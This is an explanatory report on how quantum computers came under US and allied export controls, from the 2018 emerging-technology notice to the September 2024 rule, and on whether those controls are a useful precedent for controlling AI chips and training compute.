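# Quantum computing export controls as a precedent for controlling AI chips and training compute

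## How does a technology come under export control?

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Some cover weapons, while others cover dual-use items such as lasers, machine tools and computers, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the dual-use controls and keeps the Commerce Control List, which describes the items they cover.

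Export controls recently began to cover quantum computers and the chips used to train AI models. The US government named both as candidates for control in 2018 and added quantum computers to its control list in September 2024. Some people who want tighter control of AI cite the quantum controls as a precedent. Whether they are right depends on how the controls work, what they have achieved, and what "precedent" means.

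A quantum computer holds information in qubits, which are physical systems with two levels, such as single ions or small superconducting circuits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a weighted combination of the two, and several qubits can share a joint state that can't be described one qubit at a time. A quantum algorithm manipulates these combinations so that wrong answers cancel and right ones reinforce each other. This helps only with certain problems, including factoring large numbers, and much of today's encryption relies on factoring being hard. Large quantum computers "will likely undermine the security of current cryptographic systems", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2019). The basic hardware units, called physical qubits, make errors, so it takes many of them to do the work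 of one reliable qubit.

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying numbers from large tables and adding up the results, and an accelerator does many of these steps at once. During training, developers run data through a model and gradually adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of accelerators working together for weeks or months. Companies make millions of accelerators, but still build quantum computers only in small numbers.

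### From a proposal to a list entry

Most of the dual-use items that the United States controls for national security reasons also appear on a list negotiated through the Wassenaar Arrangement. This group of 42 states agrees by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use items, which each state then controls under its own law. Its members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Russia and most of Europe, but not China.

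The yearly cycle starts with written proposals from individual members. According to Expertise France's *Updating the control lists*, a training script from the French agency for technical cooperation, members submit around 100 proposals a year. Each gives the current text of the list, the proposed change, the reasons for it, how easy the item would be to control, and any overlap with other regimes. Government specialists in the Experts Group discuss the proposals in April, June and September, and exchange written questions and answers between meetings. They take their final vote in September. A state can withdraw its proposal at any point. The remaining proposals go to the General Working Group, where policy officials consider them, and then to the December plenary, which NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes as the decision-making body.

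Consensus means that a single country can block any proposal, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. In 2019 members considered 102 proposals and agreed on about 52 percent of them, by the Wassenaar Arrangement's own count. In 2025 the members, including Russia, still updated the entries on lasers, imaging sensors and seabed surveying equipment, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems, which they no longer thought had military significance. These changes were fairly technical, though, and a member that expects to be the target of a new control can refuse it.

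A decision in Vienna binds nobody until governments write it into their own law. The founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) makes each transfer or refusal "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Governments move at different speeds. BIS took five months to put some of the December 2018 decisions into force, starting with the new technologies it thought most urgent and leaving the rest for a later rule. The European Union takes longer. The European Commission announced its list update for the 2025 decisions in September 2026, and the Council and the European Parliament then had two months to examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide from a trade software company, dates the official publication to 19 November 2026. A proposal that a state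 submitted at the start of 2025 thus took almost two years to reach European law.

In the United States the item then receives an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code of its entry on the Commerce Control List. BIS's *Commerce Control List (CCL) structure* explains these codes. In 4A906, the entry for quantum computers, the 4 stands for computers and the A for equipment, as opposed to software or technology. The last three digits indicate the reason for control and, roughly, which other countries take part in it. Numbers from 000 to 099 mark national security entries, which generally match the Wassenaar list. Numbers from 900 to 979, including 4A906, mark plurilateral controls, which several like-minded states adopt in parallel without the agreement of a whole regime such as Wassenaar.

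### What a listing does

A listed technology can still be exported, but the exporter must apply for a licence for certain destinations unless a standing exception covers the sale. The outcome depends on the review policy, which sets the starting point for officials' decision.

As of April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* requires a licence to export some items to any destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) placed quantum computers among them. For buyers in partner countries, officials apply a presumption of approval, which means they grant the licence unless they find a reason against it. For buyers in countries that are under a US arms embargo or that the United States treats as a national security concern, including China, officials apply a presumption of denial, which the applicant has to overcome. They judge applications for all other countries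 case by case.

Other entries have much milder policies. For an ordinary national security item going to China, the same regulations set a general policy of approval when the buyer and the use are civilian, and a presumption of denial only when the item would make a material contribution to weapons. Applications to export two listed products to the same Chinese company can therefore start from opposite presumptions.

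The government can also change its licence review policy without changing the control list, as it did in January 2026 for AI chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for exports of these chips from the United States to China with case-by-case review, provided that the exporter meets certain conditions. For example, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval. A count of refused licences therefore understates the effect of a presumption of denial, since many companies never apply.

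### Knowledge, publication and research

BIS's *Export*, the regulation that defines an export, covers releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, as well as shipping items abroad. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from the national accelerator laboratory in California, gives everyday examples, such as letting someone read the plans of a controlled item, discussing the technology, or giving hands-on training. A company may therefore need a licence before showing a design to one of its own foreign engineers.

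The rules have two large exclusions, and the first is for published information. Unclassified technology or software falls outside the rules once anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction, according to eCFR's *Published*, a section of the government's online edition of federal regulations. It counts as published if it is available in a library, presented at an open conference, posted on a public download site, or submitted to a journal as a manuscript. Files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm and some encryption software are still covered after publication, but officials had to write each of these exceptions into the regulations.

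BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* separately excludes fundamental research from the controls. The exclusion covers work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, as long as they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. If a company decides to keep a result to itself, the exclusion lapses and the controls can apply. The exclusion also doesn't cover controlled technology given to researchers so that they can do the work.

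Neither exclusion applies to hardware. A university team may publish everything it learned from building a quantum computer and still need a licence to export the machine. Such controls therefore restrict equipment and companies' unpublished know-how much more than openly published research.

### Section 1758 and its three considerations

The Wassenaar cycle suits technologies that specialists already understand well enough to define. In August 2018, Congress added a route for newer ones in the Export Control Reform Act. Unlike earlier export control statutes, the Act has no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes. Section 1758, now part of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, requires the president to run a standing process across government agencies to identify "emerging and foundational technologies"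 that are essential to national security and not already on the control lists. Congress intended this process to supplement the usual updating of the multilateral lists.

The section does not define "emerging". When BIS opened the process with its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), the notice that named quantum computing and AI chips among many other candidates, its first question to the public was how to define the term. The law is more definite about what the agencies must take into account:

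1. how far the technology has developed in foreign countries;
2. what effect export controls may have on its development in the United States;
3. how effective controls would be in limiting its spread to foreign countries.

Any of these three factors can be reason enough not to impose a control. If foreign laboratories already have an equivalent, the main effect is that domestic companies lose customers. If American developers depend on foreign buyers, suppliers or staff, the control can slow the work it was meant to protect. And if others can easily copy the item, buy it elsewhere or smuggle it, the item will spread anyway. The law sets no threshold for any of the three and doesn't stop agencies from weighing them badly. They are still a fair way to judge any control on quantum computers or AI chips, whichever statute it rests on.

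Once the agencies have identified a technology, the Commerce Department must control it, at a minimum by requiring a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. It can act quickly through an interim control, for example by informing a single company that it now needs a licence. The State Department must then propose the technology to the relevant multilateral regimes. If a regime has not added it after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security warrants keeping the unilateral US control. Congress evidently hoped that allies would adopt the same controls, but it did not make the US controls lapse if they declined.

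BIS can instead use the Act's general powers, which let it issue a rule without the public notice and comment period that Section 1758 calls for. It used those powers for the January 2026 chip rule, which took effect the day it was published.

### What "precedent" can mean

Under American law, BIS gets its power to control items from the 2018 Act, so it can list a new item whether or not it has ever listed a similar one. The quantum controls therefore add little to the legal case for controlling AI. At most, an earlier listing shows how officials have read the Act.

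The claim that quantum controls are a precedent may instead mean that they offer a method to copy. For the quantum entries, officials described the item by measurable technical thresholds, required a licence for every destination, sorted the destinations into groups, and persuaded like-minded governments to adopt the same text when Wassenaar members could not agree. Another government can use this method before anyone knows whether it worked. Whether it suits a new item depends especially on how many companies make the item, in how many countries, and whether officials can measure and count it.

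The claim that the quantum controls are **evidence that control works** is much harder to support, because it requires facts about outcomes. Somebody would have to show that the restricted countries ended up with fewer or worse machines than they would otherwise have had, and that the harm to research at home was tolerable. These are the three considerations of Section 1758 again, judged by results instead of forecasts. The number of governments that adopted a control is not evidence about any of them. The fact that governments listed quantum computers supports a claim about method. It is easy to go on to conclude that listing some part of AI would slow its spread, but only evidence about effects could support that conclusion.

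## What was controlled in 2018 and 2019?

In 2018 and 2019, governments placed export controls on post-quantum cryptography but not on quantum computers. Post-quantum cryptography is encryption that runs on ordinary computers and is designed to resist attack by quantum computers. It is not needed to build one. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on the control in December 2018, and the United States put it into force in May 2019. The United States did not list quantum computers until September 2024, in the rule announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies*.

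### The notice of November 2018

On 19 November 2018, three months after Congress passed Section 1758, BIS named quantum computing as a candidate for export controls. It did so in an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which American agencies use to ask for views before drafting a rule. The notice created no licence requirement and added nothing to the Commerce Control List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed 14 "representative" categories of technology, ranging from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. Quantum computing shared a category with quantum encryption and quantum sensing. The AI category had eleven examples, including neural networks, reinforcement learning, computer vision, game playing, AI cloud technologies and "AI chipsets". At the time, exporters of these technologies needed a licence only for embargoed countries, state supporters of terrorism, and certain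 restricted users and uses. BIS wanted to find out whether any specific technology within a category needed stricter controls.

Quantum computers and AI chips started out as examples on the same list. But an exporter can't tell from the category heading "quantum computing" whether the government means a whole machine, a chip, a cable, an algorithm or a training course. A control list entry has to specify that, usually with measurable thresholds, and the notice contained none.

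The Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public how far each technology had developed abroad, how controls would affect American leadership, and how mature a technology should be before the government restricts it. It first allowed a month for answers, then extended the deadline to 10 January 2019 after members of the public asked for more time.

### What industry and universities answered

*Defining “Emerging Technologies”*, a survey by Lichtenbaum, Ban and Johnson, three lawyers at Covington & Burling, counts more than 230 comments. Most commenters wanted narrow controls, and many of their reasons came from the statute. They argued that other countries already had much of the technology, that controls would slow American research, and that the United States alone could not stop the technology from spreading.

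The American Physical Society, the Optical Society and several partner organisations said in a joint comment that most quantum technology was too immature to control (Schwarber, 2019, *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for 'Emerging Technologies'*). They made an exception for quantum sensors, but thought existing list entries already covered those adequately. They worried most about deemed exports, because few people can do this work and many of them are foreign citizens. The societies also asked BIS not to control the non-quantum equipment that quantum laboratories depend on, because its supply lines were increasingly international.

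IBM, which was already building quantum computers, asked for a "do no harm principle" in fields as young as quantum computing. It warned that strict controls could undo the benefits of the National Quantum Initiative Act, a research law that Congress had just passed. But IBM had also argued for new controls on a narrow list of technologies.

The objection to controlling quantum computing was that it was too young, and the AI companies had nearly the opposite complaint. Amazon told BIS that AI and machine learning were "ubiquitous" after decades of development, and therefore not emerging. Facebook stressed that AI research crossed borders, Google wanted an exemption from the deemed export rule, and Microsoft preferred controls on particular users and uses.

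Matheny (2019), in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, gave a more useful answer because he considered AI software, chips and chipmaking equipment separately. Matheny, who directed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, thought software a poor target because it is hard to define in law and easy to copy or steal. He also advised against controls on AI chips, which he expected would push other countries to make their own. His example was the supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight, which China built with domestic processors after US controls stopped Intel from supplying them, and which became the fastest in the world. He thought chipmaking equipment a far more promising target. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made about 94 percent of it, and the newest lithography machines cost $120 million each and were hard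 to smuggle or copy.

The TaihuLight case shows that China could replace the processors in one prestige project, but it is weak evidence on whether China could make the millions of advanced chips that large-scale AI training needs. BIS followed this advice on chips only until October 2022, when it restricted AI chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2019) objected that Section 1758 refers to "technology", which in American export law means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. On that reading, BIS could have used the section to restrict the know-how behind a chip or a quantum computer, but not the hardware. The association also asked BIS to delay any new control until other governments were ready to adopt it, and to act alone only where no other country had the technology.

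Five university and medical school associations also sent a joint comment. Its definition of "emerging technologies", in the Council on Governmental Relations' *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2019), matches the semiconductor association's almost word for word. Both definitions left out anything that foreign countries were already developing, which alone would have excluded quantum computers and AI chips because several countries were working on both. The university groups also wanted BIS to define each item by specific technical parameters and avoid open-ended phrases such as "capable for use with", which exporters would struggle to interpret.

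Many of these commenters stood to lose sales or staff, which may have biased their predictions. BIS later did some of what they requested, and it waited for other governments before imposing most of its early controls. But it rejected the narrow reading of "technology" and used its new powers to control goods and software as well, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2020) observed.

### The rule of May 2019

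BIS published its first rule on "emerging technologies" on 23 May 2019. It came from the Wassenaar cycle, however, and not from the 2018 notice. With it BIS carried out five decisions of the December 2018 plenary, on the following items:

- high-power microwave transistors, which go into radars, jammers and mobile phone base stations;
- software that gets a microprocessor working again within a millisecond of an electromagnetic pulse;
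- post-quantum cryptography;
- underwater transducers designed to work as hydrophones, which help to detect submarines;
- aircraft that carry space rockets up and launch them from the air.

The Bureau of Industry and Security described all five as recent technologies that were essential to national security. This is close to the language of Section 1758, but BIS had not used that section. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Imposes Controls on Five Types of ‘Emerging Technologies’* (2019), a law firm's note to its clients, gives two reasons for thinking BIS had not used it. Wassenaar members had almost certainly been discussing the five items before Congress passed the Act. BIS also issued a final rule, effective immediately, without the public comment that Section 1758 calls for.

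The dates support this reading. The plenary made its decisions in December 2018, and comments on the notice were still coming in until 10 January, so the post-quantum control can't have been the government's response to them.

### What changed for cryptography

The post-quantum control is part of ECCN 5A002, the entry for information security products. The entry's main paragraph covers products that use strong enough encryption to keep data confidential. Digital signatures and authentication don't count. Until May 2019, the encryption had to use a symmetric key of more than 56 bits, "or equivalent".

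Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt data. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 72 quadrillion. Each extra bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try, so key length is a fair measure of the encryption's strength.

Asymmetric encryption uses a public key to encrypt data and a private key to decrypt it. Its strength depends on how hard it is to work out the private key from the public one. For RSA, a widely used method, this means factoring a very large number, which can be done much faster than trying every possible key. An RSA key therefore has to be far longer than a symmetric key to give the same protection, so the control list set a separate threshold for each type of algorithm.

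Post-quantum algorithms are mostly asymmetric too, but they rest on other mathematical problems, and specialists had not agreed on how to convert their strength to the old scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as its reason for dropping the words "or equivalent". In their place it put the term "described security algorithm", which covers everything in this table:

| What an attacker has to do | Threshold | Examples named in the entry |
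|---|---|---|
| Find a symmetric key | more than 56 bits | none |
| Factor a large number | more than 512 bits | RSA |
| Compute a discrete logarithm in a finite field | more than 512 bits | Diffie-Hellman |
| Compute a discrete logarithm in another group, such as an elliptic curve | more than 112 bits | elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman |
| Find the shortest or closest vector in a lattice (new in 2019) | none | NewHope, Frodo, NTRUEncrypt, Kyber, Titanium |
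| Find an isogeny between supersingular elliptic curves (new in 2019) | none | Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation |
| Decode a random code (new in 2019) | none | McEliece, Niederreiter |

A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and finding the grid point closest to a given position is very hard. An isogeny is a special kind of map between two elliptic curves, and the attacker has to find a hidden one. In code-based encryption, the sender adds deliberate errors to the message, and only someone who knows the hidden structure of the code can remove them efficiently. An algorithm that relies on any of these three problems falls under the entry, whatever its key size.

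The old asymmetric algorithms all rely on the difficulty of either factoring numbers or computing discrete logarithms, and Shor's algorithm could do both efficiently on a large quantum computer. No known quantum algorithm can break the new ones efficiently, which is why cryptographers were working to standardise them.

The Wassenaar list had named the same algorithms since 1998, and by the time of the change some commercial products used post-quantum algorithms that it did not name. BIS said it wanted "consistent treatment and a level playing field" between the two generations of algorithms. Otherwise, a company might have escaped the encryption rules by switching to a newer algorithm, though few products would have escaped entirely. Many use an asymmetric algorithm only to agree on a key, then encrypt the data with a symmetric key much longer than 56 bits, which was already enough to bring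 them under the entry.

BIS also gave post-quantum products the same treatment as ordinary encryption under License Exception ENC, the main standing exception to the licence requirement for encryption. A company could remove a mass-market product from the stricter controls altogether by classifying it and filing the required request or report.

BIS was updating the paperwork for an industry it already regulated, not trying to deny anyone the technology. The 2024 entry for quantum computers is a very different kind of control because it carries a presumption of denial for China.

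### Other quantum items on the lists

Another paragraph of 5A002 covers equipment designed to perform "quantum cryptography", also called quantum key distribution. Two parties exchange signals, typically single particles of light, to agree on a secret key, and anyone who intercepts the particles disturbs them and can be detected. This doesn't require a quantum computer. The Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted the paragraph in May 2019 with the rest of the entry but did not count it among the five new controls, so it must predate them. Export controls therefore covered some quantum technology by 2019, but not quantum computers.

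The remaining decisions of the 2018 plenary contained no entry for quantum computers either. The Bureau of Industry and Security implemented those decisions in September 2020. Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020) changed entries in every category of the Commerce Control List "except Category 4", where quantum computers are now listed.

At the December 2019 plenary, Wassenaar members agreed on another set of new technologies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) put six of them into force that October. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Add Emerging Technologies* lists them:

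- machine tools that combine 3D printing with computer-controlled cutting;
- software for designing the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way to print chips;
- technology for finishing the wafers from which manufacturers make 5-nanometre chips;
- forensic tools that get around a device's access controls and extract its data;
- software for monitoring communications obtained from telecom companies;
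- sub-orbital craft.

Two of the six concern advanced chipmaking, where Matheny had recommended controls, and none concerns quantum technology. This time the Bureau of Industry and Security explicitly tied the decisions to the 2018 Act and wrote that Wassenaar members had identified the six in the way the Act envisioned.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left the rest of the 2019 decisions for a later rule, *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021). Quantum computers were still not controlled after that rule. In February 2022, Export Compliance Daily's *Don't Impose Export Controls on Quantum Tech, Research Group Says* (2022) described quantum technologies as a category that BIS had listed as a candidate for controls in 2018 and might still restrict. As late as May 2023, *To Restrict, or Not to Restrict, That Is the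 Quantum Question* (2023), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, said that quantum restrictions "may soon follow" those on chips.

### Why no quantum computer entry followed

In 2019, BIS worked on a rule for one kind of quantum hardware, the dilution refrigerators that cool the qubits in some quantum computers to just above absolute zero. It was one of five rules that the Commerce Department was finishing under the 2018 Act, according to an internal status report seen by Reuters and described in *U.S. initial crackdown on advanced tech exports appears more restrained than feared* (Alper, 2019). The other four covered 3D printing for explosives, a new type of transistor, chemicals for making the nerve agent Novichok, and single-use chambers for chemical and biological work.

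Controlling refrigerators makes some sense because they are large, specialised machines and superconducting quantum computers don't work without them. But of the three major makers that Alper named, only Janis Research was American. ICE Oxford is British and Bluefors is Finnish. The draft would have covered foreign machines with a significant amount of American technology or components, but foreign buyers could have bought any other machine from a European company. Some other types of quantum computer don't need such a refrigerator.

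The department planned to propose the five rules to international bodies before they took effect in the United States, reversing the order Congress had set in Section 1758. This would spare American companies from facing the controls alone at first, but it would take longer, until mid-2021 at the earliest according to Alper. Gibson Dunn thought this search for agreement might partly explain the delay.

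The Australia Group, in which governments coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons materials, agreed to control the nerve agent chemicals and the single-use chambers in February 2020. BIS added them to the Commerce Control List that June, making them the first technologies it had formally identified as emerging. It had issued no such rule for the refrigerators by October 2020. It is unclear whether the United States formally proposed a quantum entry to Wassenaar members in these years.

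BIS had the legal power to act alone. Leiter (2020), in *Commerce Department Will Move Forward With More Stringent Export Controls*, pointed out that since 2012 BIS had been able to place a new technology under temporary control at once and work out the permanent rule later. In January 2020 it did this for a narrow type of AI software that analyses satellite images. It could have done the same for quantum computers but chose not to.

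### The complaint that BIS was slow

BIS repeatedly fell behind its own timetable. In October 2019 Eileen Albanese, a BIS director, promised that regulations on emerging technologies would come "shortly" (Fortnam, 2019, *Commerce official lays out regulatory schedule on export controls for new technologies*). In January 2020, about seventeen months after the Act became law, Leiter noted that BIS had not yet identified any technology under Section 1758. He expected a rule within weeks, but the first one came in June.

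Members of both parties in Congress grew impatient. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate Democratic leader, urged the department to speed up. Republican senator Tom Cotton told Reuters that he was "disappointed at the lack of political will" at the department, and complained that China was still buying technology with clear military uses.

The delay also affected the review of foreign investment. Once BIS identifies a technology as emerging, it becomes a "critical technology" for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign stakes in American companies. Without a list, the committee's new powers covered fewer technologies. Gibson Dunn reported that in August 2020 three Republican senators introduced a bill that would have let the committee's chair and one other member designate such technologies themselves. The following month, a House Republican task force complained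 about the missing list.

In *Unfinished Business*, a staff paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, Rafaelof (2021) criticised a "significant delay" and a lack of clarity about BIS's process and methods. In January 2024, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) went further and wanted BIS to control technologies that "may appear benign today" before anyone turned them into weapons.

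The critics had a good case that BIS was slow, but that doesn't mean it should have listed quantum computers sooner. RAND advised against quantum controls in early 2022, in a report funded by the Defense Department. According to Export Compliance Daily, RAND found that open scientific research was still driving progress and that many of the best researchers worked outside the United States. Controls would therefore have hindered American laboratories without doing much to hold back foreign ones.

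These are good reasons to wait under Section 1758. But BIS had explained so little about its methods that outsiders had trouble telling whether it had decided to wait or had not yet made a decision.

### How the dates came to be confused

It is unclear who first misdated the quantum computer controls to 2018 or 2019, but the mistake is easy to make. The 2018 notice includes "quantum computing" among its examples, and the May 2019 rule has "Emerging Technologies" in its title and "post-quantum" in its text. Someone who has read only summaries of them could reasonably assume that BIS proposed a control on quantum computers in 2018 and adopted it in 2019.

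Press coverage and legal commentary made it easier to confuse controls on refrigerators with controls on quantum computing. Alper wrote of rules covering "products like quantum computing", although the draft was about refrigerators. A month later Leiter listed "quantum computing" among the technologies under consideration and mentioned the refrigerators only in brackets.

The same blurring appears in academic work. *Democratization of Quantum Technologies* (Seskir, Umbrello and colleagues, 2022) cites the May 2019 rule when it says that Wassenaar controls apply to some quantum technologies, which is correct at least for quantum key distribution. It later mentions the Wassenaar Arrangement as a means of limiting the distribution of "even much smaller quantum computers". The Wassenaar list had no entry for quantum computers in 2022, but a reader who puts the two passages together would conclude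 that its members already controlled them.

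## How did quantum computers come under control in 2024?

Spain appears to have been the first country to put quantum computers on a control list, with a ministerial order of 26 May 2023. *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024), a page from Germany's national research network, DFN, dates the official documents of France to February 2024, the United Kingdom to April, Canada to May and Germany to July. It also lists the Netherlands but gives no date. The United States followed all of these countries with a rule that took effect on 6 September 2024.

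It is less clear when Japan began controlling quantum computers. Fortune (2024) named Japan, along with the Netherlands, among the countries that the American rule exempted because they had similar measures. But BIS grants that exemption item by item, so Japan's inclusion doesn't prove that it had already listed quantum computers.

The early French, Spanish, British, Dutch and Canadian controls all start at 34 qubits and use the same error thresholds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations*. They are licence requirements, though the article calls them bans. New Scientist asked dozens of governments for the scientific basis of the numbers, and they replied that it was secret. The United Kingdom also refused the magazine's freedom of information request on national security grounds, according to an extract on Slashdot. A European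 Commission spokesperson told the magazine that member states were free to adopt their own measures, so the numbers didn't come from an EU law.

The American entry and the one that the EU adopted a year later, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), have the same eight rows of thresholds, the same exemption for one type of machine and the same four explanatory notes. Governments working separately would not all have arrived at these numbers, so they must have shared a draft. If Spain's order already had the same thresholds, that draft existed by May 2023.

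### Why Wassenaar did not adopt the entry

The draft most likely came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can block any addition to the control list. In May 2024 EU ministers promised to work on adding to EU law some controls that Wassenaar had not adopted. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that Valdis Dombrovskis, the European Commission's top trade official, described these as controls "agreed at multilateral level but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia".

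SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, likewise writes that a Russian veto kept several additions off the Wassenaar list and led a growing number of states to adopt them on their own. The law firm Hogan Lovells says Russia has used the veto since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It adds that the EU's 2025 list, which includes quantum computers, took in items that were blocked at the multilateral level but supported by EU member states.

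None of these accounts identifies a meeting at which Russia rejected the quantum entry, and Wassenaar members keep their deliberations confidential. Another member may also have objected. But Russia is the only country that officials have publicly blamed, and it had a clear motive, because the countries proposing new controls were already restricting exports to it. In an explanatory memorandum, the European Commission (2025) wrote that the regimes still made some changes to their lists in 2024, but that Russia's behaviour kept the number small.

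The United States acted later than its allies for reasons other than Russia's veto. According to Lawfare, a US control list entry for quantum computers had been proposed in 2021. Disagreements between agencies reportedly delayed it, as did the worry that acting alone would slow American progress and hurt American companies. By September 2024, acting alone was less of a problem because several allies already had the control. In announcing its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the controls had "broad technical agreement among our international partners".

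### The rule of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) created 18 new entries. Eleven of them cover quantum items, and the rest concern metal 3D printing, heat-resistant coatings and advanced chipmaking. The bureau put the rule into force at once and asked for comments afterwards. Exporters of quantum items to partner countries had 60 days to apply for licences or change their internal procedures before they needed to comply.

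BIS cited national security and regional stability as its main reasons for requiring a licence to export the quantum items to any destination. It normally cites only national security for items related to conventional weapons, because a multilateral regime has agreed to control them. No regime had agreed to control the quantum items, so BIS added regional stability as a unilateral reason. That also makes the items "critical technologies" for the review of foreign investment.

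BIS used the rule to set up the 900 series for plurilateral controls. It also said it would still try to get the items onto the Wassenaar list, as Section 1758 requires. That effort is unlikely to succeed as long as Russia can veto additions.

### Which quantum computers the entry covers

Entry 4A906 uses two measures, the number of physical qubits and the C-NOT error. A C-NOT is a basic operation on two qubits that flips the second one if the first is in state 1. Quantum computers build their calculations from operations like this, and two-qubit operations usually go wrong more often than operations on a single qubit. The C-NOT error is the average error rate for pairs of neighbouring qubits. A machine falls under the entry if its error is at or below the limit for its size:

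| Physical qubits | C-NOT error at or below |
|---|---|
| 34–99 | 10^-4 (1 in 10,000) |
| 100–199 | 10^-3 (1 in 1,000) |
| 200–349 | 2 × 10^-3 |
| 350–499 | 3 × 10^-3 |
| 500–699 | 4 × 10^-3 |
| 700–1,099 | 5 × 10^-3 |
| 1,100–1,999 | 6 × 10^-3 |
| 2,000 or more | any error rate |

Only qubits that are "fully controlled", "connected" and "working" count. A qubit is fully controlled if the operator can calibrate it, set its starting state, perform operations on it and read it out. Qubits are connected if the machine can carry out a two-qubit operation between any pair, even if it has to pass their states through the qubits in between. A qubit is working if it performs to the machine's specifications. So neither a company nor a customs officer can put a machine in a higher row by counting broken qubits or every structure on the chip.

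The entry covers machines that run a calculation as a sequence of operations and machines that first entangle many qubits, then compute by measuring them one after another. It exempts annealing machines, which start in a simple low-energy state and slowly change the conditions until the qubits settle into a pattern that represents a good solution to a problem such as scheduling. Commercial annealers don't perform C-NOT operations, so the error limits could not apply to them anyway.

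The entry also covers qubit chips, control components and measurement devices specially designed for a listed computer, so a company can't avoid the control by shipping a machine in pieces. Two companion entries cover software and technology for developing or producing these parts. The new entries don't cover programs that run on a quantum computer, such as one for factoring large numbers.

### Why BIS combined two measures

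The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that neither the number of qubits nor the error rate is a sufficient measure on its own. The number of qubits shows how much progress a company has made in designing the parts and making them work together, which it must do to build much larger machines, while the error rate shows how good the qubits are. A small machine with excellent qubits may be easier to scale up than a large one with poor qubits.

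A rough calculation shows how much the error rate matters. Suppose a program needs 1,000 C-NOT operations and errors occur independently. At an error rate of 10^-3, the chance of running without an error is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. At 10^-4 it is about 90 percent, and at 6 × 10^-3 only about 0.2 percent.

The error limits loosen as machines get bigger, because a large machine can use some of its qubits to correct errors. Error correction spreads the information of one reliable qubit over many physical qubits and checks them repeatedly for errors. This works only if the physical error rate is low enough, which for the most widely studied method means below about 1 percent. BIS wrote that the error rate a machine can tolerate rises with its size and levels off at 1 percent at around 2,000 qubits. It didn't explain why the top row has no error limit.

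BIS also gave little explanation for starting at 34 qubits. It wrote that a "near-term generation" of machines would reach this size at the required error rate, and that this showed a high level of technological sophistication. But a 34-qubit machine can't do anything an ordinary computer can't, because describing its full state takes 2^34 numbers, about 17 billion, which fit in the memory of a large server. So the lowest row covers machines that demonstrate skill in building quantum computers but are far too small to threaten encryption.

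Controlling quantum computers before they become dangerous makes sense if the aim is to slow a rival's development, since waiting until then would be too late. But it also means the control covers research machines with no direct military use.

### How real machines compare

The following table applies the thresholds to four well-known machines, using the companies' own figures. The comparison is approximate because companies often report the error of a slightly different two-qubit operation, which they use to build the C-NOT.

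| Machine | Qubits | Two-qubit error | Limit for its size | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow (2024) | 105 | 1.4–3.3 × 10^-3, depending on the chip | 10^-3 | No |
| IBM Heron (2024 version) | 156 | about 3 × 10^-3 | 10^-3 | No |
| Quantinuum Helios (2025) | 98 | about 8 × 10^-4 | 10^-4 | No |
| D-Wave Advantage2 (2025) | more than 4,400 | not applicable | exempt | No |

Willow and Heron have enough qubits for the second row, but their error rates are too high for it to cover them. Advantage2 has by far the most qubits but is exempt because it is an annealer.

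Helios comes closest to being controlled. With 98 qubits it belongs in the first row, where its error rate is about eight times too high for the entry to apply. With two more qubits of the same quality, it would move into the second row and need a licence for every destination. The error limit rises tenfold between 99 and 100 qubits, but at most doubles at each later step up to 2,000 qubits. A company could exploit this jump by selling a 99-qubit machine, though it is unclear whether the control influenced the design of Helios.

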